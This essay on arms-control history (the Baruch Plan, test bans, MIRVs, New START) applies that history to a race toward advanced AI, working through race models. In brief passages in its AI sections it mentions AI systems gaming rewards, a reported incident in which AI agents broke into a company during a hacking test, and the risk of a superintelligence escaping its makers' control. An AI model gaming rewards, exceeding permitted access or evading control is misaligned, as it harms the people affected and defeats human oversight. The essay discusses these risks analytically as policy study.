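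Soviet secrecy was a large part of the problem. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and inspectors would have seen both the programme and how weak the country was after the war. Trager cites the Soviet refusal to accept strict monitoring and sanctions as an early example of a problem that later arms agreements also faced. But the American commitment was shaky too. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks, and Baruch would not compromise on the veto. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951. In their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, they write that support for radical control schemes can be broad but also "tenuous and cynical".

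The plan would also have treated the two countries unequally. If it had broken down after a few years, the United States would still have known how to make a bomb, while the Soviet Union would have lost the time it needed to learn. Rabitz (2025) argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* that such unequal abilities, together with uncertainty about what a technology will do, usually prevent strong agreements while the technology is new.

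The failure is good evidence that Stalin would not have accepted full international control on any terms the United States could offer. It is weaker evidence that no agreement was possible, because later governments reached several agreements by asking for much less.

### What the treaties limited

For five years from 1958, American, British and Soviet negotiators tried to ban all nuclear tests. They could not agree on how many inspections to allow for underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. By 1963 the United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union would accept at most three. The three countries avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty they signed that August. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect without on-site inspections.

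It greatly reduced fallout, but it did little to stop the arms race. The Soviet Union and the United States each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. (A joint halt to hydrogen bomb tests in 1950 might have achieved more, because at that time neither country had a design to improve.)

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 did more, limiting each country to two missile defence sites, later cut to one, with 100 interceptors at each. That was far too few to stop a retaliatory attack, so neither side had to build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. Sceptics can reply that the two countries gave up little, because the defences of the time worked badly. The United States closed its only site within months of finishing it. Still, governments had been ready to spend a great deal on these systems, and the treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew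 in 2002.

### How multiple warheads escaped

A second agreement in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. By then the United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets.

These made a first strike more tempting. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use up all 1,000 missiles to destroy 500 and be left with none. If each missile carries $m$ warheads, it can destroy

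$$\frac{m}{2}$$

silos. With ten warheads per missile, 200 missiles could destroy all 1,000 of the rival's silos, leaving the attacker with 800. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, explain that leaders who fear such an attack may feel pressure to launch first in a crisis.

Negotiators discussed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles in 1970, taking positions much like those of 1946. The United States proposed to ban testing and deployment, with inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested such a missile, proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests. The American offer would have kept the Soviet Union behind, while the Soviet offer would have let it catch up, with no way to check what its factories were making. A ban on flight tests alone would have been easy to monitor, but it needed to be in place before the first American tests in 1968.

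The American programme was partly an answer to Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty removed most of that reason, but the programme continued. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so once the Soviet Union had the technology in the mid-1970s, American silos were in more danger. By Glaser's test, the programme looks like mistaken arming. Henry Kissinger, who had managed American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

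In 1993 the United States and Russia agreed to scrap all land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The treaty never took effect, and Russia withdrew from it in 2002, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Rabitz expects lock-in to weaken most agreements that come this late.

But the late agreements of the Cold War are a partial exception. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how a banned Soviet missile looked identical from outside to a permitted one, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Deployed long-range warheads later fell from around 12,000 at the height of the Cold War to 1,550 (Connecticut Public, 2026). The treaties were only part of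 the reason, since the deepest cuts came after Soviet leaders had decided they no longer wanted the rivalry, but the treaties did let each country see that the other was cutting.

Trager writes that arms control generally "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". These treaties did limit the two most powerful countries, but each gave up only weapons that the other gave up too.

### Fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers

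In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Six or seven countries had them at the end of that decade, and nine have them today. The earlier count depends on whether one includes India, which had tested a device in 1974 but built no arsenal.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began to sign in 1968, recognises five nuclear powers. Its other members promise never to get nuclear weapons. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left.

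The treaty's effect is hard to judge because the governments most willing to sign had already decided against a bomb. American protection made a bomb less necessary for West Germany and Japan, and American pressure helped to end programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Trager notes that some critics even blame the treaty system for spreading nuclear weapons, since help with civilian reactors may have started some countries on weapons programmes. Kennedy also meant his words as a warning for governments to act on, not a firm prediction. If they did act on it, the small number of nuclear powers today doesn't prove that he was wrong about where things were heading.

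About thirty countries considered or began nuclear weapons programmes, but only ten, counting South Africa, built a bomb of their own. This counts against the claim that every country able to build a dangerous weapon will eventually do so. The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not last, however. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that the treaty's review conference ended this May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row, and that several European governments want to be covered by French and British nuclear weapons as well as American ones.

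### Weapons that nobody built

Matthijs Maas collected cases of restraint in his essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), and Katja Grace made a similar list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Both were looking for lessons about artificial intelligence, but their examples come from many fields. Grace's include human cloning and releasing chemicals to cool the climate. She also lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but wonders whether countries held back from them only because they weren't useful. The same doubt applies to most weapons countries could have built but didn't.

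In 1954, soon after the Bravo test, Edward Teller's laboratory at Livermore proposed a 10,000-megaton bomb, which was never built. It would have released about 670 times as much energy as Bravo but, by the usual rule for blast, damaged only about 76 times the area. A general who wanted to destroy cities would have done better with more bombs of ordinary size. In 1950, Leo Szilard described a hydrogen bomb wrapped in cobalt that might cover whole continents with radioactive dust. No country is known to have made one. Both weapons were useless partly because they were so dangerous, since the fallout would also have reached the country that used them and its allies. Danger and uselessness therefore aren't always separate explanations for restraint. Governments will often give up a weapon that threatens their own people, but we can't infer much from that about whether they would give up one that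 threatens only others.

The United States spent several years developing a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor. The missile would have flown low over enemy territory, trailing radioactive exhaust. Engineers ran the engine successfully, but the Pentagon cancelled the project in 1964, mainly because ICBMs could do the job faster and more cheaply. Russia later revived the idea, perhaps because such a missile could fly around American defences. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia tested its Burevestnik missile in October 2025, after several catastrophic failures, and claimed that it flew 14,000 kilometres. They think it is still years from deployment. Countries that give up a weapon because it is useless may return to it if they later find a use for it.

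China is a better example of restraint. According to Kristensen and Korda, it had the technology for multiple warheads by the early 1980s but did not deploy them until 2014, although both of its main rivals had thousands. It also kept nearly all of its warheads in storage, away from its missiles. Other countries clearly found multiple warheads useful, and China could have afforded at least a few. Its leaders seem to have decided that a small force was enough to deter an attack, which fits Kenneth Waltz's argument. They could make that choice without trusting anyone or thinking the weapons were immoral.

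It is much harder to find a government that gave up a very useful weapon mainly because of the danger to other people. The ban on blinding lasers comes fairly close. Countries agreed to it in 1995, when several armies could build the lasers, and most have kept to it. But armies gave up little by accepting the ban, because they could still shoot enemy soldiers.

Selection effects skew lists like these in both directions. Maas points out that a technology nobody pursued leaves few records, so there are probably more cases than we know about. But an inventor's sketch of a weapon doesn't show that anyone was seriously tempted to build it. The most informative cases are those in which a government turned down a weapon that it could have had and its rivals did have.

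### Ready, but not armed

From the late 1950s the Swedish government paid for research that was officially about protection against nuclear attack but also taught its scientists much of what they would need to build a bomb. This policy, which politicians called freedom of action, let them put off the decision until 1968, when Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then many officers and politicians had concluded that a bomb would cost too much and make Sweden a target. If Sweden had begun full production in 1958, it would have had a weapon, and people and institutions with a stake in keeping it, before the debate was over.

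How safe this policy is depends on timing. If the rival builds first, the period for which it has the weapon alone is roughly

$$\text{time to notice} + \text{time to build} - \text{time the rival needs}$$

Suppose the rival needs four years to build the weapon, and its opponent notices after one. If the opponent has made no preparations and needs five years to build its own, the rival has the weapon alone for two years. If preparation has cut those five years to two, the opponent finishes a year before the rival.

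Preparation also makes trust easier. In the stag hunt, a country that held back while the other armed got a payoff of 0. If being ready to catch up quickly raises that payoff to 0.8, A should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above one in six, rather than one in two.

In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell hoped that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could replace the weapons themselves. A country that attacked with a secret bomb would know that its victims could make their own within weeks. The economist Thomas Schelling thought such a world would be more nervous than the present one. In a serious crisis every government would worry that its rival had started to rebuild, and the first to finish could attack the others' factories. Schelling's objection is strong if rebuilding takes weeks and destroying a few targets would stop it, but it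 is weaker before anyone has the weapon, because a first bomb takes years to build and there is more time to notice the work.

The policy has other drawbacks. A rival may not believe that the government is only doing research, just as Soviet leaders did not believe Nixon when he gave up biological weapons. Spies can steal the results, and scientists who have spent ten years preparing to build something will usually want to build it. The policy also needs better intelligence than the United States had about Germany in 1943 or Soviet missiles in 1960. But intelligence and research cost far less than a full programme, and they let the government change its mind.

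### Three arsenals in 2026

The United States and Russia now rely on a different kind of readiness, keeping stored warheads that they could load onto their existing missiles and bombers. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Stored warheads would need some preparation before use, while retired ones are waiting to be dismantled.

| | Deployed | Stored | Retired | Total |
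|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | about 34 | 586 | – | 620 |
| All nine countries | 4,012 | 5,733 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, although much of that came from a new estimate of how many Russia has. In 2020 the United States expected Russia to add a large number of shorter-range nuclear weapons, but Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, find that it still hasn't.

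No treaty limits any of these forces. Knox (2026), *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, counts New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, as the eighth agreement of its kind since 1972. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 inspections a year of the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the American government was still highly confident that Russia had not gone far beyond the limits. Kristensen and Korda's estimate of 1,596 warheads on Russian ballistic missiles is slightly above the limit. The difference may be an error in the estimate, which is much harder to check without inspections and exchanges of data.

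In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, supported the idea. She told senators that a year's extension would not slow American preparations against China and would stop Russia from starting "a rapid upload campaign" (quoted in TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a new treaty should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

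Neither the United States nor Russia could double its nuclear forces overnight. The Federation of American Scientists' *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* explains that adding warheads to American land-based missiles would probably take months, and that submarines would have to return to port in turn. Bombers could be armed more quickly, and the United States could supply its own with nearly 700 more bombs and cruise missiles. These delays give each government some time to see what the other is doing before it responds, but also a reason to fear falling behind.

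China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, and the US Defense Department thinks China is developing the ability to launch on warning. The United States wants China to join the next treaty. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same words about nuclear war in 1985, two years before their first treaty.

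China refuses to negotiate cuts because its arsenal is so much smaller, and numbers are harder to agree on among three countries than between two. Two rivals can both accept equality. But some Americans want more warheads deployed because of China's build-up, on top of those meant for Russia. If each of three countries insisted on having as many warheads as the other two combined, their arsenals $a$, $b$ and $c$ would have to satisfy

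$$a=b+c,\qquad b=a+c,\qquad c=a+b$$

Adding these together gives $a+b+c=2(a+b+c)$, which is possible only if all three countries have no warheads. A treaty among the three would therefore require at least one to accept fewer warheads than its two rivals combined. A country whose weapons can survive a first strike can safely accept fewer, as China did for decades.

Countries can also agree to share information without agreeing on how many weapons each may have. Under New START, the United States and Russia sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about their nuclear forces. China could exchange similar notifications with the United States without giving up any warheads, and it already has an agreement with Russia to announce missile launches in advance.

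## The same argument about advanced AI

Some researchers, technology companies and American officials now make the arms-race argument about artificial intelligence, often with the Manhattan Project as their model. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be at least as good as the most capable people at nearly every mental task, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be far better than anyone. ASI might follow AGI quickly through an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many researchers now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here.

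### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that artificial superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and that countries with it would have "complete dominance" over countries without it. He thought that China could still win and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He also thought that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to spend longer on safety, then use its strong position to set up a worldwide safety regime.

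In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan said it was "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win the race. By September 2026, President Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else.

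AI companies make the argument too. OpenAI told the American government that restrictions on using copyrighted material would damage the country's prospects against China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that it was important to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in 2024 for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

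Competition can also weaken a company's commitment to its own promises. OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites press reports that the team never received it and that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that prominent safety researchers resigned from leading laboratories that year, complaining that launch schedules were taking precedence over safety. None of this shows that competition with China was the reason. A company's nearest competitor is often another American company, and losing to it would not endanger the country.

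### Is China racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun. Governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced systems, and researchers still moved between leading companies and countries. Many of the best models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run them. A government that believed world domination was at stake would probably have spent much more and stopped both the movement of researchers and the release of open-weight models.

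They and Rendall and colleagues also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race. He found that neither public statements nor the available evidence on investment showed China racing to superintelligence, and that the idea came almost entirely from people connected with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which, like the Air Force in the missile-gap years, has something to gain from a large foreign threat. American policy hasn't always looked like racing either. The government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

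There is some evidence on the other side. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes heavy Chinese state investment in chip-making, and policies in both countries to get ahead in the most advanced chips. In October 2025, NBC News reported in a headline that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Low government spending is also weaker evidence in the case of AI than it was for the bomb, because private companies pay for most AI work. Public silence proves little, since the Soviet Union said nothing about its biological weapons programme.

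But the public evidence shows more clearly that China is competing in AI than that it is trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. Chips have many uses, so investment in them doesn't establish that goal. In 1957, American analysts misjudged Soviet missiles because they inferred intention from ability.

That isn't enough to dismiss premise 1 (the rival will build it whatever we do), because even a modest chance of a rival programme can justify building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race regardless. They say no rival is certain to, and that American racing could convince China that it must race too. This is a good objection to "whatever we do", but most governments will have to decide without being certain whether a rival will build.

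### What a lead would be worth

People who favour racing expect the first country with AGI to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for "complete world domination". The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s gave the United States far less power than that. Katzke and Futerman argue that ASI could provide such an advantage only if it overcame nuclear deterrence and arrived suddenly, because gradual progress would let other countries keep up or interfere in time.

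Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile shield that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even artificial superintelligence (ASI) would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest imagining AI capability as numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Keeping a large lead would be difficult, because a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Security specialists rate protection against theft on a five-point scale, where five means being able to stop a top-priority operation by a capable state. Most observers put AI companies at two or three.

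The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the economic and social effects of AI will take decades, because people adopt inventions much more slowly than researchers make them. If this is right, being a year ahead in the laboratory might bring little military power. The rapid progress in AI models since the essay was published does not refute this claim, which is about adoption. The essay also calls the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, but this is a less persuasive reason for calm. Rendall and colleagues point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

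The size of the advantage also affects premise 3 (our building it would reduce the harm). The second country to get the bomb could still deter the first. If ASI were decisive, the second country to build it would be unable to retaliate, and its programme would have protected nobody. Building ASI would then help only in proportion to the chance of winning, and Rendall and colleagues stress that nobody can guarantee a US victory. If ASI were not decisive, finishing second would not be the catastrophe that is supposed to justify racing.

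### When the winner loses too

Unlike a bomb, an ASI would act by itself, which is part of what would make it useful in war. It would also have aims, which might differ from the ones its makers intended. Researchers call preventing this the alignment problem. It is hard partly because developers train many systems by rewarding them for good results, and capable systems find unintended ways to get the reward. As evidence that some systems already break rules knowingly, Rendall and colleagues cite reports on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

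An AI system that could overpower every other country's armed forces could also overpower those of the country that built it. A country that won the race and then lost control of its system would therefore lose along with everyone else. Katja Grace warned of this in a 2023 *Time* essay arguing that AI is not an arms race. The United States faced no comparable risk from its own bombs once physicists had ruled out igniting the atmosphere.

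Nobody can settle how dangerous ASI is with a calculation, as the physicists believed they had done for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though such an AI need not be superintelligent or cause a catastrophe. In a review that year, the researcher Rose Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the risk to humanity was large or that there was none.

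Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the case for racing should think the risk of losing control of AI is high, though they do not estimate it. The case for racing assumes that winning would bring a decisive lead, which requires very rapid improvement. Rapid improvement makes losing control more likely because it leaves little time to check that methods of control still work.

They illustrate how a government might still decide to go ahead. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling an ASI if it builds one. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It therefore builds the ASI, because a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20 percent chance.

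The answer changes easily. If American restraint, backed by inspections, reduced the chance of a Chinese ASI to 5 percent, holding back would be safer. If human extinction were ten times as bad as Chinese dominance, the break-even formula for premise 4 would allow an added risk of only about 2 percentage points, even if building made a Chinese ASI impossible. And Katzke and Futerman think that loss of control is one of three dangers a racing country would have to survive. China might attack before the system was finished, and the few people in charge of a finished one might use it to take power at home. If each danger had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be

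$$1-0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

This is more than the 20 percent from holding back.

Other dangers would come earlier, while both countries were still building. Leaders who feared that AI could find their submarines might keep more weapons ready to launch. Faster weapons would leave less time to check a warning than Petrov had. A country falling behind might partly automate its launch decision, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

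Defenders of speed reply that safety research needs advanced systems to study, and that AI may eventually do much of the research itself, so slowing AI would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level before the next ones replace them. Their answer is strong as long as safety work takes people and time. It would be weaker if AI systems could do the work at the same accelerated pace, but in a race their owners would be tempted to use them to get further ahead. Many of the other dangers also need laws and treaties, which faster computers do not speed up much.

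### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of $n$ teams has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster for everyone with probability $1-s$.

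A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. If $e$ is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all choose the same level of safety. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is better than losing by $e$, but only if the system works, so the gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cost is an extra chance $\varepsilon$ of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in $n$. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

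$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives a number above 1, they take full precautions.

If two teams with $\mu=1$ and $e=1$ both start at complete safety, a team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses 0.005, so it cuts. Both keep cutting until $s=0.5$, where the gain and the loss from a further cut of 0.01 are each 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent. Both teams would have been better off taking full precautions, because they would have been equally likely to win and the winner's system would have worked.

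The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with $\mu=1$.

| What teams know | Two teams, $e=1$ | Two teams, $e=0.5$ | Five teams, $e=1$ | Five teams, $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely in these cases, which complicates the case for a national AGI project. Merging American companies would reduce the number of teams, but the project would increase enmity if it frightened China. Going from five moderately hostile teams to two very hostile ones lowers the risk only from 60 to 50 percent if nobody knows anyone's capability, and hardly at all if everybody knows everyone's.

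"Racing to the Precipice" reports a surprising result from its model, which is that information can increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. The model assumes that every team is racing, so it doesn't cover cases like the German bomb, where better intelligence would have helped. A country that learns its rival isn't racing has no reason to cut safety.

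The model leaves a lot out. It assumes that teams choose once, cannot agree to slow down, and always lose speed by taking precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team. The percentages therefore show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, but should not be read as forecasts.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker result. In its model, everyone suffers the same catastrophe no matter who causes it, so the catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision and they race however large it is. This follows only if waiting can't make the catastrophe less likely, which is the "whatever we do" assumption again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed or stop at any moment, and the size of the danger does matter. They race when the danger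 is low and may either race or slow down together when it is intermediate. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

### The frustrated runner-up

Stafford and colleagues asked which competitor is most likely to cut corners. In their model, two countries gradually learn about a risky technology and decide when to deploy it. Waiting makes the technology safer but gives the other country time to win.

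A simplified version shows how the country behind might reason. Suppose it will certainly lose unless it deploys a system it doesn't fully understand. That gamble has a chance $w$ of winning and $d$ of causing a disaster. If a disaster costs 1 and losing costs $e$, gambling is better when

$$e>\frac{d}{w+d}$$

With a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of disaster, the country gambles if losing is more than 0.4 times as bad as a disaster. If its chance of winning is only 5 percent, it gambles only if losing is more than 0.8 times as bad as a disaster.

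The most dangerous laggard is one that hates to lose and still has a fair chance of winning. If it caught up, it could be more careful, because its better knowledge would let it get the same performance with less risk. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led to unsafe development. Under the paper's payoffs, if players either always or never cut corners, racing unsafely is the only equilibrium when the maximum chance of disaster is below about 52 percent.

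This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to buy time for safety. A moderate American lead might let American developers slow down while giving China a reason to gamble. An enormous lead might discourage China from competing, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a country with no hope of winning has the strongest reason to attack the project.

### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

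AI companies can earn money from each new system as soon as it is ready, whereas governments paid for nuclear weapons and never sold them to the public. Better AI systems could also cure diseases and make people richer, so delaying them would delay benefits that the hydrogen bomb did not offer. Commercial use may also speed up lock-in, because businesses as well as armies come to depend on the technology.

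The AI race also has more competitors. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Two governments could limit missiles that only they could build, but an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would also have to bind companies at home and eventually developers elsewhere. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide for everyone.

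Copying an AI model is also much easier than copying a bomb. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union designs, but the Soviets still had to find uranium and build factories. A stolen finished model doesn't have to be rebuilt, although running it takes skilled people and a lot of computing power.

AI capabilities are much harder to measure than missile numbers. Rendall and colleagues describe current measurements as imprecise and often wrong, and two governments could easily disagree about who was ahead. Analysts argued over Soviet launchers in 1961, but those were physical objects, and satellites eventually found them. Inspectors could also count data centres and chips. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a limit on computing power would slowly lose its effect.

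Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they think inspectors could easily tell an ASI project from ordinary commercial AI. They may be right about a secret government programme on its own site. It is less clear how inspectors would tell whether a company was improving a product or approaching ASI, since the company might be doing both with the same system.

### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Two years earlier he had wanted democracies to use AI for military superiority. The two positions are compatible if the slowdown is mutual, but a company that slowed alone would lose customers without making its competitors safer. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and, according to a New York Times headline that month, said that a smart president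 was all it took to control AI.

Later that month Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzes the accord using a race model with three reasons why companies go too fast. They are impatient, other people bear part of the risk, and each wants to beat the others. An agreement among competitors most directly addresses the third. It does much less to make companies consider the risk to people outside the industry, and an American agreement does nothing to slow companies in China.

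Faster safety research might not be enough to end the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes slowing down easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as quickly as capability. Companies would still need a way to know that the others had slowed down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites related work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make this harder.

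For governments, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider two alternatives to racing. One is a form of deterrence that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. It could buy time without requiring trust. But if data centres became too secure to hack, the threat would depend on missiles, and a government might fire them at a building it had misidentified. Nuclear early-warning systems made similar mistakes, even though a missile is much easier to recognise than a training run.

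The other alternative is an agreement with inspections and penalties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for it with a table of payoffs in which a country gets 3 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. With these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should still race.

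Their case therefore depends on the extra benefits they expect from cooperation, such as shared safety research. If those raised the value of mutual restraint to 4, the payoffs would match the stag hunt in the last section, and a country should hold back if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. Katzke and Futerman's figures are more favourable to restraint, with 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their table prints the two unequal outcomes in an unusual order.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. The two papers differ mainly over how much better mutual restraint is than the other outcomes, and neither offers a way to measure that.

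Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries start by sharing what they learn about alignment, which requires no agreement. Each has a reason to do so, because no country wants its rival to lose control of an ASI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Stafford and colleagues warn that a safety discovery can increase the risk if it persuades a government to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. If a government would refuse a 30 percent chance of disaster but accept 15 percent, a discovery that halves the danger raises the actual risk from zero to 15 percent. If the government would have deployed the system anyway, the same discovery makes everyone safer.
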